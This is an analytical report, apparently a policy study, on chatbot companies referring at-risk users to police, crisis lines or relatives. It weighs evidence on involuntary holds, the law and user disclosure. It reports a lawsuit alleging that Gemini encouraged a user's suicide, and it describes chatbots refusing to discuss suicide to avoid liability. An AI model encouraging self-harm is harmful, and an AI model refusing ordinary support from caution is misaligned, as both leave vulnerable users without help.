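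In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 49.6 per cent of respondents worried that 988 would send law enforcement, and 47.7 per cent worried that they would have to go to hospital. A third thought that someone might end up in jail. Of the respondents who had recently had suicidal thoughts, 58 per cent were willing to use the line, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The survey doesn't show that fear of police caused this difference, since people with suicidal thoughts might also feel hopeless about getting help or have had a bad experience with another service.

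Whether the policy saves lives overall depends on how many people it deters from calling and how much more a dispatch helps than an ordinary call. Suppose the line sends emergency services without consent to 10 of every 1,000 callers, and fear of this keeps another 100 people from calling. The policy then saves lives overall only if a dispatch is more than ten times as likely to prevent a death as an ordinary call. That is plausible when an attempt is under way, but much less so when a counsellor is unsure of the risk. If the policy deters only 10 people, it breaks even when a dispatch and an ordinary call are about equally likely to prevent a death.

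The two sides disagree partly because neither number is known. Dispatch rates range from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent between centres. Their callers are unlikely to differ that much, which suggests that some centres could send police less often. Researchers could compare what happens to callers at centres with high and low rates, but they would need to follow people after the call ends.

A chatbot could tell users how rarely a call to 988 leads to a visit, and when counsellors may send help without consent. People who wrongly assume that every call brings the police might then decide to call, while those who can't accept the risk could choose a line with a different policy.

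## Work out what an involuntary hold does to the person held

A police visit can end in an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hold the person against their will. A hold seems to increase the danger for some patients, though many people see it as the safe choice when somebody may be suicidal.

### Who can order a hold, and for how long

All 50 US states allow an emergency hold, typically of 24 to 72 hours, according to *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*. The usual grounds are that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, or "gravely disabled", which broadly means unable to look after themselves. To keep the person longer, the hospital generally needs a court order. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state can't commit someone who is not dangerous and can live safely in the community. In 1979 it required "clear and convincing"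 evidence for commitment, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

A doctor or a police officer usually decides whether someone is held for the first few days. The rules differ by state, as Pim Welle, chief data scientist at the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, explained to the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. In Florida, a police officer or a clinician can start a 72-hour hold. In North Carolina, two doctors must agree within 24 hours, and the person may then wait up to 10 days for a judge's review. In Pennsylvania, one emergency doctor of any specialty can order a hold of up to five days.

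*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes how involuntary holds work in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. A worried relative calls a hotline, and a county official called a delegate decides whether the family member needs an evaluation. Delegates approve 84 per cent of calls. They may refuse if the caller did not personally witness the behaviour, which could be a problem for an AI company that has only read someone's messages. But police officers can bring someone in without asking a delegate, so a report to the police avoids this check.

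A doctor must examine the person within two hours of arrival and speaks to whoever made the referral. Of 16,630 people whom doctors evaluated for the first time, 78 per cent were then placed on a hold. Courts later allowed hospitals to keep 29 per cent of the original group for up to about 20 days.

### How often doctors and police use holds

Emanuel and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 million holds a year in the United States, or 357 per 100,000 residents. A study by Karakus and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2025), found a lower average of 214 per 100,000 across 32 states and Washington, D.C., with rates ranging from 13.5 in Tennessee to 876 in Florida. Karakus and colleagues think most of this gap comes from how states define and record commitments. Real differences probably exist too, since Welle puts the rate in Trieste, an Italian city known for its community care, at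 8 per 100,000.

According to Welle, the only national count of involuntary holds is in the FBI's background-check database for gun buyers, which researchers can't use. He says no other county in Pennsylvania keeps digital records of its holds. If AI referrals caused thousands of extra holds, most states couldn't detect them.

### What strict and lenient doctors reveal

Comparing people doctors held with people they sent home gives little evidence of what a hold does, because doctors try to hold the patients in most danger. If more of the held patients later die, the cause could be the hold or the illness that led to it. Researchers call this confounding by indication.

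Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing doctors. In Allegheny County's emergency departments, a doctor who becomes free takes the most urgent patient on the list, so which doctor a patient sees during a shift is close to random. Some doctors are much stricter than others. Doctors near the lenient end of the range held 64 per cent of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end held 93 per cent.

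Suppose that a lenient doctor and a strict doctor at these two points each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor holds 290 more of them. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die, the extra holds are the likely cause, and the effect is 3 in 290, or about one death per 100 extra holds. In general,

effect of a hold = (difference in outcome rates) / (difference in hold rates)

The 290 are people whom one doctor would hold and the other would send home. Emanuel and colleagues call these cases "judgment calls" and estimate that they make up 43 per cent of evaluations. The table gives their estimates for this group. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

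| Outcome for judgment-call patients | If sent home | If held | Plausible size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime charge within three months | 3.3% | 5.9% | 0.4 to 4.8 points higher |
| Death by suicide or overdose within three months | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.2 to 1.8 points higher |
| Use of a homeless shelter within a month, among people with no stay in the previous year | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.1 points lower to 3.1 higher |
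| Earnings in the following quarter | $1,253 | $125 | $160 to $2,090 lower |

Emanuel and colleagues describe the loss of earnings as 19 per cent because they compare it with the $6,065 that people with jobs earned in the quarter before. Many judgment-call patients had no job, so for that group the estimated loss is nearly everything they would have earned, though the margin of error is wide. The researchers found no significant loss among people held for five days or less.

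Lost work and housing could help explain the extra deaths and charges. An employer may treat several days of unexplained absence as resignation, and someone living with a relative may not be allowed back. People may also return to drugs with a lower tolerance, but that would probably cause deaths to cluster right after discharge, and they did not. The holds also did not lead to more outpatient care.

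### How far to trust the result

The finding on deaths is less secure than the one on violence. The main analysis left out deaths among people who had already faced a violent crime charge. When the researchers included them, the increase fell from 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when they measured doctors' strictness in two other ways, while the increase in violent crime charges remained significant in all three checks.

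The New York Fed study compares the patients of different doctors. A direct comparison of held and released patients would mislead if the people in hospital were sicker to begin with, which is the objection the writer Freddie deBoer raises in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. Patients looked alike across doctors in age, sex, history and the reason for the evaluation, though the records could miss how ill someone seemed in the room.

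His better point is that doctors affect patients in ways other than deciding whether to hold them. Emergency doctors don't treat anyone on the psychiatric ward, which limits the problem for people who stay, but they do advise the people they send home. If lenient doctors are also better at calming patients and arranging help, that difference in care explains some of the apparent harm from holds.

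The method also assumes that a strict doctor would hold everyone a lenient one would. DeBoer doubts this because one doctor may worry more about aggression and another about suicidal thoughts. Welle replied that doctors who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others. The published correlations are positive but modest, so some doctors are probably strict with one kind of patient but not another.

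### Why it doesn't cover the clearest emergencies

The study can't measure what a hold does for a woman who has just tried to hang herself if she would be held whichever doctor she saw. The hold may save her life. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* warns against concluding that all holds do more harm than good. The study also left out people under 18 or over 64 and anyone with an earlier evaluation, so its results can't be applied directly to teenage chatbot users.

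Allegheny County may hold people whom other places would send home. In 2012 a man shot people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital after staff had considered evaluating him for another hold, and doctors there still feel pressure to be cautious. In the study, 46 doctors held every patient they evaluated. In a county that holds fewer people, the patients doctors might disagree about would be sicker, and a hold might help them.

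### Patients who seem to benefit

Ross and colleagues studied 196,610 visits by American veterans who came to emergency departments or urgent care with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. They estimated that 11.9 per cent would attempt suicide within a year if admitted and 12.0 per cent if not. But among people who had attempted suicide in the past day, admission was associated with a risk 7 to 10 percentage points lower. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a review of the research, notes that the study found no such benefit for people who had only suicidal thoughts or who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier.

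The average effect was near zero, but results differed widely between patients. Ross and colleagues used a model to link admission to a lower risk for 28 per cent of patients and a higher risk for 24 per cent. They estimated that choosing patients by expected benefit could cut attempts by 16 per cent and admissions by 13 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network lists confounding and the restriction to veterans among the study's limitations. Doctors may have seen signs of danger that were not recorded.

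Goldman-Mellor, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide Risk Among Hospitalized Versus Discharged Deliberate Self-Harm Patients*, faced the same difficulty in studying 57,312 Californians who went to emergency departments after harming themselves. Admitted patients were about twice as likely as discharged patients to die by suicide within a year. After adjustment for recorded differences, admission was still linked to 5.4 extra suicides per 1,000 men, but there was no clear difference among women. Hidden risk factors could explain the remaining gaps only if they at least tripled the risk of suicide and were at least three times as common among admitted patients. That is a large imbalance, but clinicians look for such factors when deciding whom to admit. The records also didn't show which admissions were involuntary.

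The Allegheny and veterans' studies can both be right. A person who tried to die last night may try again tomorrow, and a locked ward prevents that. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for a month gains less from a few days in hospital and may lose their job because of the stay. The veterans' study also included people who agreed to go into hospital, and it mostly counted nonfatal suicide attempts, whereas the Allegheny study counted deaths, including overdoses.

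The timing of an attempt doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, though. Petitions in Allegheny County cited a suicide attempt in 59 per cent of the judgment-call cases, but the published figures don't show how recent or serious those attempts were. If many had happened within the past day, the findings would be harder to reconcile.

### Suicide after discharge

In the first three months after people leave a psychiatric hospital, their suicide rate is about 100 times the global average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Beyond risk*. For people who were admitted because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, it is about 200 times the average.

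The patients were already in unusual danger, so these figures don't show that hospitals cause suicides. In the California study, about 7 in 1,000 self-harm patients died by suicide within a year, 70 times the rate in the state's general population. Even among those who went home from the emergency department, the rate works out at roughly 40 times the general one. A hospital may protect someone for two weeks and then send them back to the same troubles with no follow-up appointment. Suicides would then peak after discharge even if the stay did some good.

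The peak in danger after discharge weakens the argument that a hold gets people through the most dangerous period. Research cited in *Beyond risk* found that this danger did not depend on how long people had stayed.

### How people experience holds, and whether they avoid care later

Patients and their carers describe detention as traumatic, humiliating and frightening, especially when police take part, according to *Tri-Response Police, Ambulance, Mental Health Crisis Models in Reducing Involuntary Detentions*. Some say it made paranoid beliefs worse. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jordan and McNiel in which patients who felt coerced during admission were more likely to attempt suicide after leaving. Feeling coerced may have added to the risk, or the patients who most resisted admission may already have been more desperate.

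There is less evidence that people avoid care afterwards. In Allegheny County, about 47 per cent of judgment-call patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, would have used outpatient care if doctors had sent them home. The effect of a hold on that share was between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 15. The study found no sign of avoidance, but it could have missed a sizeable drop in care. Welle also pointed to a large fall in refills of antipsychotic medication, but it was not statistically significant.

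Researchers know least about how detention affects young people. *Detention of children and adolescents under mental health legislation* reports that about a fifth of young psychiatric inpatients are detained, but that few studies have explored their views. Nearly a third of people receiving treatment for a first episode of psychosis or mania entered it involuntarily, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026). Five years later, they were coping less well than patients who had entered voluntarily, but doctors are most likely to detain the most unwell people, so involuntary treatment may not be the cause.

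A hold can also damage the relationship with whoever asked for it. Emanuel and colleagues heard many accounts of people who, after a bad stay in hospital, cut ties or tried to cut ties with those who had referred them. These accounts are anecdotal, but they matter for trusted contacts, because a friend who receives an alert and calls for an evaluation may be one of the few people the user confides in.

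### Beds, waits and bills

A doctor can order a hold without having a psychiatric bed to offer. The person may then stay in the emergency department, which hospitals call boarding. Thomas (2026), in *Bridging the Rift*, suggests ways for emergency doctors and psychiatrists to reduce boarding. *An Observational Study of Telemental Care Delivery*, which covers rural emergency departments, notes that some judges commit a patient only if a bed is available.

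Knopf (2026) reports in *‘The story is always the same’* that North Carolina's leaders are trying to cut unnecessary commitments and expand voluntary treatment. More beds might shorten the waits, but *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* describes conflicting evidence on whether adding beds reduces suicides.

AI referrals at their present volume would not strain this system. Even if every one of OpenAI's roughly 800 police referrals a year led to a hold in the United States, the total would rise by less than 0.1 per cent. The hypothetical suicide referrals could strain it. If one in 20 of the 206,000 Americans referred each week were held, there would be about 536,000 extra holds a year, an increase of nearly half. If each hold lasted 12.5 days, the typical stay in Allegheny County's Medicaid records, these patients would fill about 18,000 beds at any one time.

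The person held may have to pay for part of the hospital stay. Insurance doesn't always cover all of it, and hospitals can bill patients who never agreed to treatment. Emanuel and colleagues put the cost of a typical stay at $8,375, more than the average employed person in their study earned in a quarter, but they had no data on how much patients were billed.

### Would AI referrals add mostly borderline cases?

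Many people referred by mistake would not be borderline cases for a hold. Most doctors would send home someone who was referred for writing a thriller, for example, and the harm to that person would come from the police visit and the hours in hospital.

But relatives and police, the most likely routes for a chatbot alert, already refer many patients who are judgment calls. Emanuel and colleagues' figures, when combined, suggest that about 56 per cent of the people referred by relatives and about half of those referred by police were judgment calls, compared with about 16 per cent of everyone else, mostly people referred by medical staff. These estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that clinicians filter out more of the doubtful cases before they reach the emergency department.

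AI referrals would probably add more doubtful cases, because the software detects what people write, and far more people write about suicide than attempt it. Someone who thinks about death every evening can trigger alerts for weeks, while someone who has taken pills may stop typing. A worrying transcript could also make a doctor reluctant to send the person home. One doctor told Welle that he "rarely" felt certain of his decision at the end of an examination. Most AI referrals that end in a hold would therefore probably be judgment calls.

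The net effect of these holds on deaths would depend heavily on how many were judgment calls. If nine in ten were, and each raised the risk of death by one percentage point, as in Allegheny County, the remaining hold, in a clear emergency, would have to lower that person's risk by nine points to offset the added risk to the others. Very few patients have close to a 9 per cent risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. If only half of the holds were judgment calls, a reduction of one point in each clear emergency would be enough.

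The case is weaker for the threats of violence that OpenAI now reports. OpenAI's threshold for reporting should exclude many doubtful cases, and Emanuel and colleagues found no effect of holds on violent crime charges among people police had referred. Some people doctors sent home may have been arrested instead, which would hide any harm from the holds. A company could also set a high threshold for suicide, but the users at highest risk are not necessarily those who benefit most from hospitalization. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes this point about risk scores for veterans.

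Hospital records could show whether this argument is wrong. If strict and lenient doctors held nearly the same share of AI-referred patients, few of the cases would be judgment calls. It would also help to know how many of these patients had attempted suicide in the previous day, because that group gained most in the veterans' study.

Researchers could measure the effect of the referral itself by comparing users whose chats went to strict reviewers with those whose chats went to lenient ones, if the company assigned reviewers at random. Emanuel and colleagues made a similar comparison using the delegates who decide which calls lead to an evaluation, but even with 14,102 cases they couldn't tell whether an evaluation raised or lowered the risk of death. OpenAI's 800 referrals a year would be far too few, so several companies would have to pool their data for years.

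## Work out what the law demands and whether people will stop disclosing

Nearly every AI referral starts with something a person chose to type. If a law makes companies refer more people, and users hear about it, some may stop disclosing such things. Companies would then have fewer warnings to pass on, and those users would lose whatever help the chatbot might have offered.

### What American law requires and allows

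California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal talk that includes referring the user to a crisis line. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, but not how many people acted on them. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those are higher. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires referrals to crisis services. Neither law requires a company to tell the police or a relative.

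Federal law leaves that decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers may reveal, but it lets them give messages to a government agency if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. The act dates from 1986, and it isn't clear that it covers conversations with a chatbot. If it does, the exception fits an overdose in progress better than an attack eight months away, as the one in Tumbler Ridge was.

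Lawsuits could require more of AI companies than these statutes do. In March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, who, according to the complaint, had formed a romantic relationship with the Gemini chatbot. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the father alleges that the chatbot encouraged Gavalas to kill himself so that the two could be together. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that the company never restricted it.

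A flag for sensitive content doesn't mean that anyone judged Gavalas to be in danger, and a harmless user can set off a filter repeatedly. Still, 38 flags in five weeks is more than one a day, and he had reportedly uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. The suit argues mainly that Gemini was a defective product. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the flags could also support the simpler claim that Google had enough warning and should have stepped in.

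### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), if a chatbot user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the company would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

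The bill is not yet law. On 5 December 2026 it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. DLA Piper warned that it could then take years for all the provisions to come into force.

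The crisis rule is a form of signposting, but it is more intrusive than adding a phone number to a reply. If Canadians used ChatGPT as much as Americans do in the earlier example, the software would rightly interrupt about 20,000 people a week and wrongly interrupt about 150,000. A company would also depend on crisis lines it doesn't control. If every counsellor on the 9-8-8 line is busy, the company may have no human "available at that moment" to offer.

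Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced, does not require companies to report anyone to the police. They would have to publish any criteria they have for notifying police and the number of notifications they make. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police force, the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Publishing these numbers would fill a gap, since OpenAI has not committed to reporting its referrals by country.

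Governments also face constitutional limits on how far they can push companies to search people's chats. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights involved. Lior raises the same concern about the Fourth Amendment in the United States. The more closely a government directs the scanning, the more easily a defendant can argue that the company was searching on the state's behalf.

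### The duty that therapists have

The closest legal model for a duty to report comes from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar but let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

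Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow it and four that have neither rule. Many of the laws are narrow. Arizona's applies only if the patient has made an explicit threat of imminent serious harm against an identifiable victim and seems able and willing to carry it out.

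The police knew about Poddar before the murder, so a rule that only required therapists to tell the police would not have saved Tarasoff, who needed a warning herself. A chatbot company can rarely warn the potential victim, because a user who rages about "everyone at work" hasn't named anybody, and even a named victim may be hard to find.

The company also differs from a therapist in other ways. A therapist can question the patient in person, knows some of their history, has dozens of patients rather than millions and can arrange hospital care. A company has an exact record of what the user wrote, perhaps over hundreds of hours, but it has no clinical relationship with the user and usually can't check whether what they wrote is true. It most resembles a therapist after one of its reviewers has read a conversation and decided that the user is dangerous. The comparison is weak for the great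 majority of chats, which nobody at the company reads.

### Lior's case for a duty and Diab's case against

Lior argues that anyone with special knowledge of a serious threat and the means to act on it should have a duty to act. She thinks it is easier to justify requiring AI companies to speak up than therapists, because the companies make weaker promises of confidentiality. The duty would also let courts ask whether people at the company behaved reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot counts as a defective product.

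In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior acknowledges that if companies are liable for what they know, they may stop monitoring users, although she expects courts to reject deliberate blindness. She therefore proposes a narrow duty that begins only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. That duty would cover OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, but a small company could avoid it by never hiring reviewers.

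Diab also worries that a duty to report would make companies fear liability and send police large numbers of ambiguous cases, as already happens with child abuse material. People who use chatbots to think through painful feelings in private would say less or stop altogether. He considers a triage agency, modelled on the Canadian body that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, but concludes that while it might reduce over-reporting, it would still rely on companies constantly scanning private conversations. He would rather have governments, police and clinicians work out voluntary standards with the companies.

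A defender of Lior's duty could answer that voluntary standards also need constant scanning, and that a user who fears the police won't care whether the company chose to report them or was legally required to. Under a voluntary standard, there is also nobody to hold the company responsible for applying it badly.

Diab could reply that Lior's point about confidentiality is about the law, while his own is about what users expect. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and a report to the police may feel like a betrayal even if the terms of service allow it. Lior herself notes that critics often see weak digital privacy as a failure of the law, which makes it an awkward basis for a new duty.

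Both accept that companies will monitor chats and sometimes report people. They disagree about whether a company should be liable for not reporting someone, and the answer depends largely on how companies and users would react to that liability.

### How a vague threshold raises the number of referrals

The earlier calculation about child abuse images assumed that a company knows which cases the law requires it to report. Under a vague law, the company has to guess. Suppose reviewers assess 10,000 flagged users and estimate that 100 each have a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, 900 have a 5 per cent chance and 9,000 have a 0.5 per cent chance. The table shows what happens if the company refers everyone above a given level of risk.

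| Lowest risk referred | People referred | Really dangerous | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 110 | 1.1% |

If the law clearly set the threshold for referral at a 10 per cent risk of attack, the company would refer 100 people. If it thought a regulator might later set the threshold at 1 per cent, it would probably refer 1,000, because 900 extra reports would cost it little and one missed attacker could cost it millions. It would also expect a regulator or jury to look at the case only after an attack, when even a 5 per cent risk would seem obvious.

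The extra 900 reports would include 45 dangerous people, so they would have some value. But they would also include 19 harmless people for every dangerous one, and police would have to investigate everyone reported to find out who was dangerous.

In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the heritage committee that, by his count, Bill C-34 postpones 50 key decisions, leaving 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that doesn't exist yet. For police notifications, the bill uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious bodily harm, which is looser than OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk. The phrase only defines what companies must disclose, but they may well treat it as the standard the government expects of them.

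For now, companies would feel pressure mostly from the crisis rule, because they risk a large penalty if they fail to interrupt a suicidal user but only annoy a novelist if they interrupt her. The bill's due diligence defence could protect a company that followed a sensible procedure and still missed someone, but companies may not rely on it much until a case shows what counts as sensible.

### Whether duty-to-warn laws led to more killings

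After the Tarasoff ruling, many therapists predicted that patients would stop talking about violence or stop coming. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) tested whether this led to more deaths and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent, or about 0.4 per 100,000 people.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the work, describes the method. States adopted these laws in different years and some never did, so he could compare each state with itself before and after its law while allowing for national trends. In simplified form, he estimated

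log of homicide rate = α × (mandatory law) + β × (optional law) + controls + state effect + year effect

where each law term is 1 if the state has that kind of law in that year and 0 if it doesn't. The state effect absorbs anything permanently different about a state, and the year effect absorbs anything that changed everywhere at once. An α of about 0.05 means 5 per cent more homicides under a mandatory law. His data ran from 1981 to 2003, a period in which about 80 per cent of states changed their law. The controls included unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and the tax on beer.

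He also checked whether the laws seemed to affect crimes that therapy should hardly influence, such as car theft. He found no such effect, which makes it less likely that states happened to pass the laws just as crime in general was rising.

The study has serious weaknesses. Homicide rose and fell sharply in these years, partly because of crack cocaine, which reached different states at different times. Edwards had only rough measures of crack's spread: federal cocaine arrests from 1993 and drug deaths before that. Economists have since shown that this kind of before-and-after comparison can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects change over the years. Edwards also had no data on what patients told their therapists, so even if the laws did raise homicides, it may not be because patients disclosed less.

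The effect also looks too big. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share was similar, the laws would have had to cause extra killings equal to half the number that all recent patients commit. That could happen only if the laws drove away or silenced a large share of the most dangerous patients. A smaller effect is more plausible, but it would be hard to distinguish from zero in a study of this kind.

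In surveys that Edwards cites, 25 per cent of therapists in 1978 said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and 60 per cent in 1993 saw at least some reluctance over sensitive matters. He points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty made them easier to sue. Another survey found that psychologists were 30 per cent more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily after the ruling. If a duty on AI companies had a similar effect on the clinicians who receive their referrals, it would lead to more involuntary holds in the doubtful cases where the Allegheny County study found harm.

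### What liability does to suicide

The evidence on suicide is just as mixed. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9 per cent more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws but no effect among adults. The laws concern threats to other people, so a suicidal teenager would rarely trigger one. Teenagers who don't know this may keep quiet about everything for fear of being reported, but many adults wouldn't know it either, so the same fear should have raised adult suicides too.

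A later study suggests that the professionals' reaction may matter more than the patients'. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, compared states from 1981 to 2013 by which doctors a family could sue after a patient's suicide. Suicides were 9.3 per cent higher where only psychiatrists could be liable, while holding other doctors liable was associated with a fall of 10.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to psychiatrists being able to decline patients who seem likely to attempt suicide, whereas other doctors mostly can't and so take more care.

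These effects are again large for a change in who can be sued, and other differences between the states may account for some of them. The explanation still fits AI companies well, because a company can turn away a risky user more easily than any psychiatrist can, by closing the account or having the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. If the law penalises companies for what happens after conversations about suicide, ending them early may be the easiest way to comply, and the user may then have nobody to talk to at night.

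Fear of a hold could stop people from disclosing suicidal thoughts even without a new law. The survey of 988 and 911 use described earlier found that many people worry about ending up in hospital if they call, but it doesn't show how many hide those thoughts as a result.

### Why people tell chatbots things they hide from others

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of chatbot users. It draws on written testimony from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. A third of the users said they had feared other people's judgment, and about a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. About a third had no friend or professional they could reach at the time. One had been fighting with her boyfriend, her only support.

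A referral involves another person, which people with these reasons were trying to avoid. Someone who chose a chatbot so as not to burden her mother may be especially upset if the chatbot company then alerts her mother.

None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One user became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. With so few people, the true share who would call could still be as high as about 6 per cent. But the result makes it seem less likely that 10 or 20 per cent of users would follow a signpost to 988, as in the higher rows of the earlier table. It also counts against an interruption rule like Canada's if the interruption ends the conversation, because 60 per cent of the users did something useful after talking to the AI, such as calling a therapist, speaking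 to a friend or trying a coping technique.

The sample leans towards people who like chatbots. Mental Health America, a charity, recruited them through its website and newsletter, and 79 per cent were satisfied with the conversation. Anyone who died after talking to a chatbot couldn't take part. Only four respondents said that active suicidal thoughts had led them to the chatbot. Respondents answered in May and June 2025, before OpenAI published its procedure for police referrals or launched trusted contacts, so the survey can't show how people behave once they know that a company may tell someone.

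Some users already disguise what they say. One asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder instead of asking about themselves. A therapist would probably ask a patient who did this a follow-up question, but a chatbot may just answer. Users can also present a plan as fiction. They can switch to another chatbot in a minute, while finding a new therapist may take months, and if the new chatbot runs on their own computer, no company can read the conversation. People with the most to hide have the most reason to do these things, and hiding from a monitored chatbot is easier than hiding from a therapist.

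On the other hand, people will stop disclosing only if they know about the policy. Therapists often explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, but chatbot users rarely read the terms, and the NPR reporter's colleagues hadn't heard of trusted contacts. Most users probably don't think about referrals, although that could change quickly if police arrested someone famous because of a chat.

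Even a small change in behaviour would affect many people. OpenAI refers about 15 users a week to police over threats to others. If fear of being reported stopped one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million users who write about suicide each week from doing so, that would be 1,350 people, or about 90 for every referral. Most of them would lose only a crisis number and a sympathetic reply, a much smaller loss than a murder that police could have stopped. But some would otherwise have gone on to call a friend after writing to the chatbot.

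### How to measure silence

No published study has measured whether referral policies make chatbot users disclose less. A large company could find out quickly by showing a plain notice about its referral policy to a random group of users a few weeks before everyone else, then comparing what share of each group writes about suicide or violence during those weeks. The same policy would apply to both groups, so only their awareness of it would differ.

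The study would need about a million users in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall from OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15 per cent. Threats of violence are so much rarer that even a study of this size might miss a large drop in them.

If researchers counted only explicit messages, users who had started to hint instead would look as if they had stopped disclosing. Researchers would also need to read a sample of vaguer conversations, with privacy safeguards, and later ask users whether they had told anyone else. They should also track how many people in each group stop using the chatbot. A fall in disclosures would be good news if the notice led suicidal users to confide in friends and counsellors instead, but users who moved to an unmonitored chatbot would have less protection than before.

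An ethics board might object that the notice could stop someone in danger from disclosing it. The company could answer that users have a right to know the policy, and that the study affects only when they learn about it.

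## Choose the recipient, the threshold and the way of handing over

Most of the benefit of a referral policy comes from the few cases in which the danger is real, but every referral carries some risk of harm. A company should therefore refer a user only if

q × B > H

where q is the chance that the danger is real, B is the expected benefit of a referral when it is real, and H is the expected harm and cost of any referral, right or wrong. Put another way, q has to be higher than H / B. That ratio differs between recipients, so a company needs a much higher threshold for sending a police car than for texting the user's sister.

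The rule compares a referral with doing nothing. If several options pass, the best one has the largest q × B − H.

### A worked example

B and H need a common unit, and one crude choice is days of life. A death would then count as 15,000 lost days, or about 41 years, and a lesser harm as the number of days a typical person would give up to avoid it.

In the earlier suicide example, about 0.2 per cent of the people referred would die by suicide within a year, so q is 0.002. Nobody has measured what share of these deaths each response would prevent, but suppose that showing a crisis number prevents one in 200, an alert to a trusted contact one in 25, and a visit by a mobile crisis team or the police one in 20.

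The Allegheny County study estimated about one extra death per 100 holds in judgment-call cases, or 150 days of life lost per hold. We assume that such a hold follows 5 per cent of police visits, 1 per cent of team visits and 0.2 per cent of alerts to contacts. The other harm figures in the table are guesses that cover fright, embarrassment and staff time. For police visits, they also include a one in 30,000 chance of being killed, which is within the range calculated earlier.

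| Action | Benefit, q × B (days) | Harm from holds (days) | Other harm (days) | Total harm, H (days) | Lowest q that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis number | 0.15 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Alert a trusted contact | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Send a mobile crisis team | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1 in 330 |
| Send police | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 1 in 80 |

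When q is 1 in 500, the crisis number and the trusted contact both pass the test, and the trusted contact does the most good. The mobile team narrowly fails, and the police fail by a wide margin.

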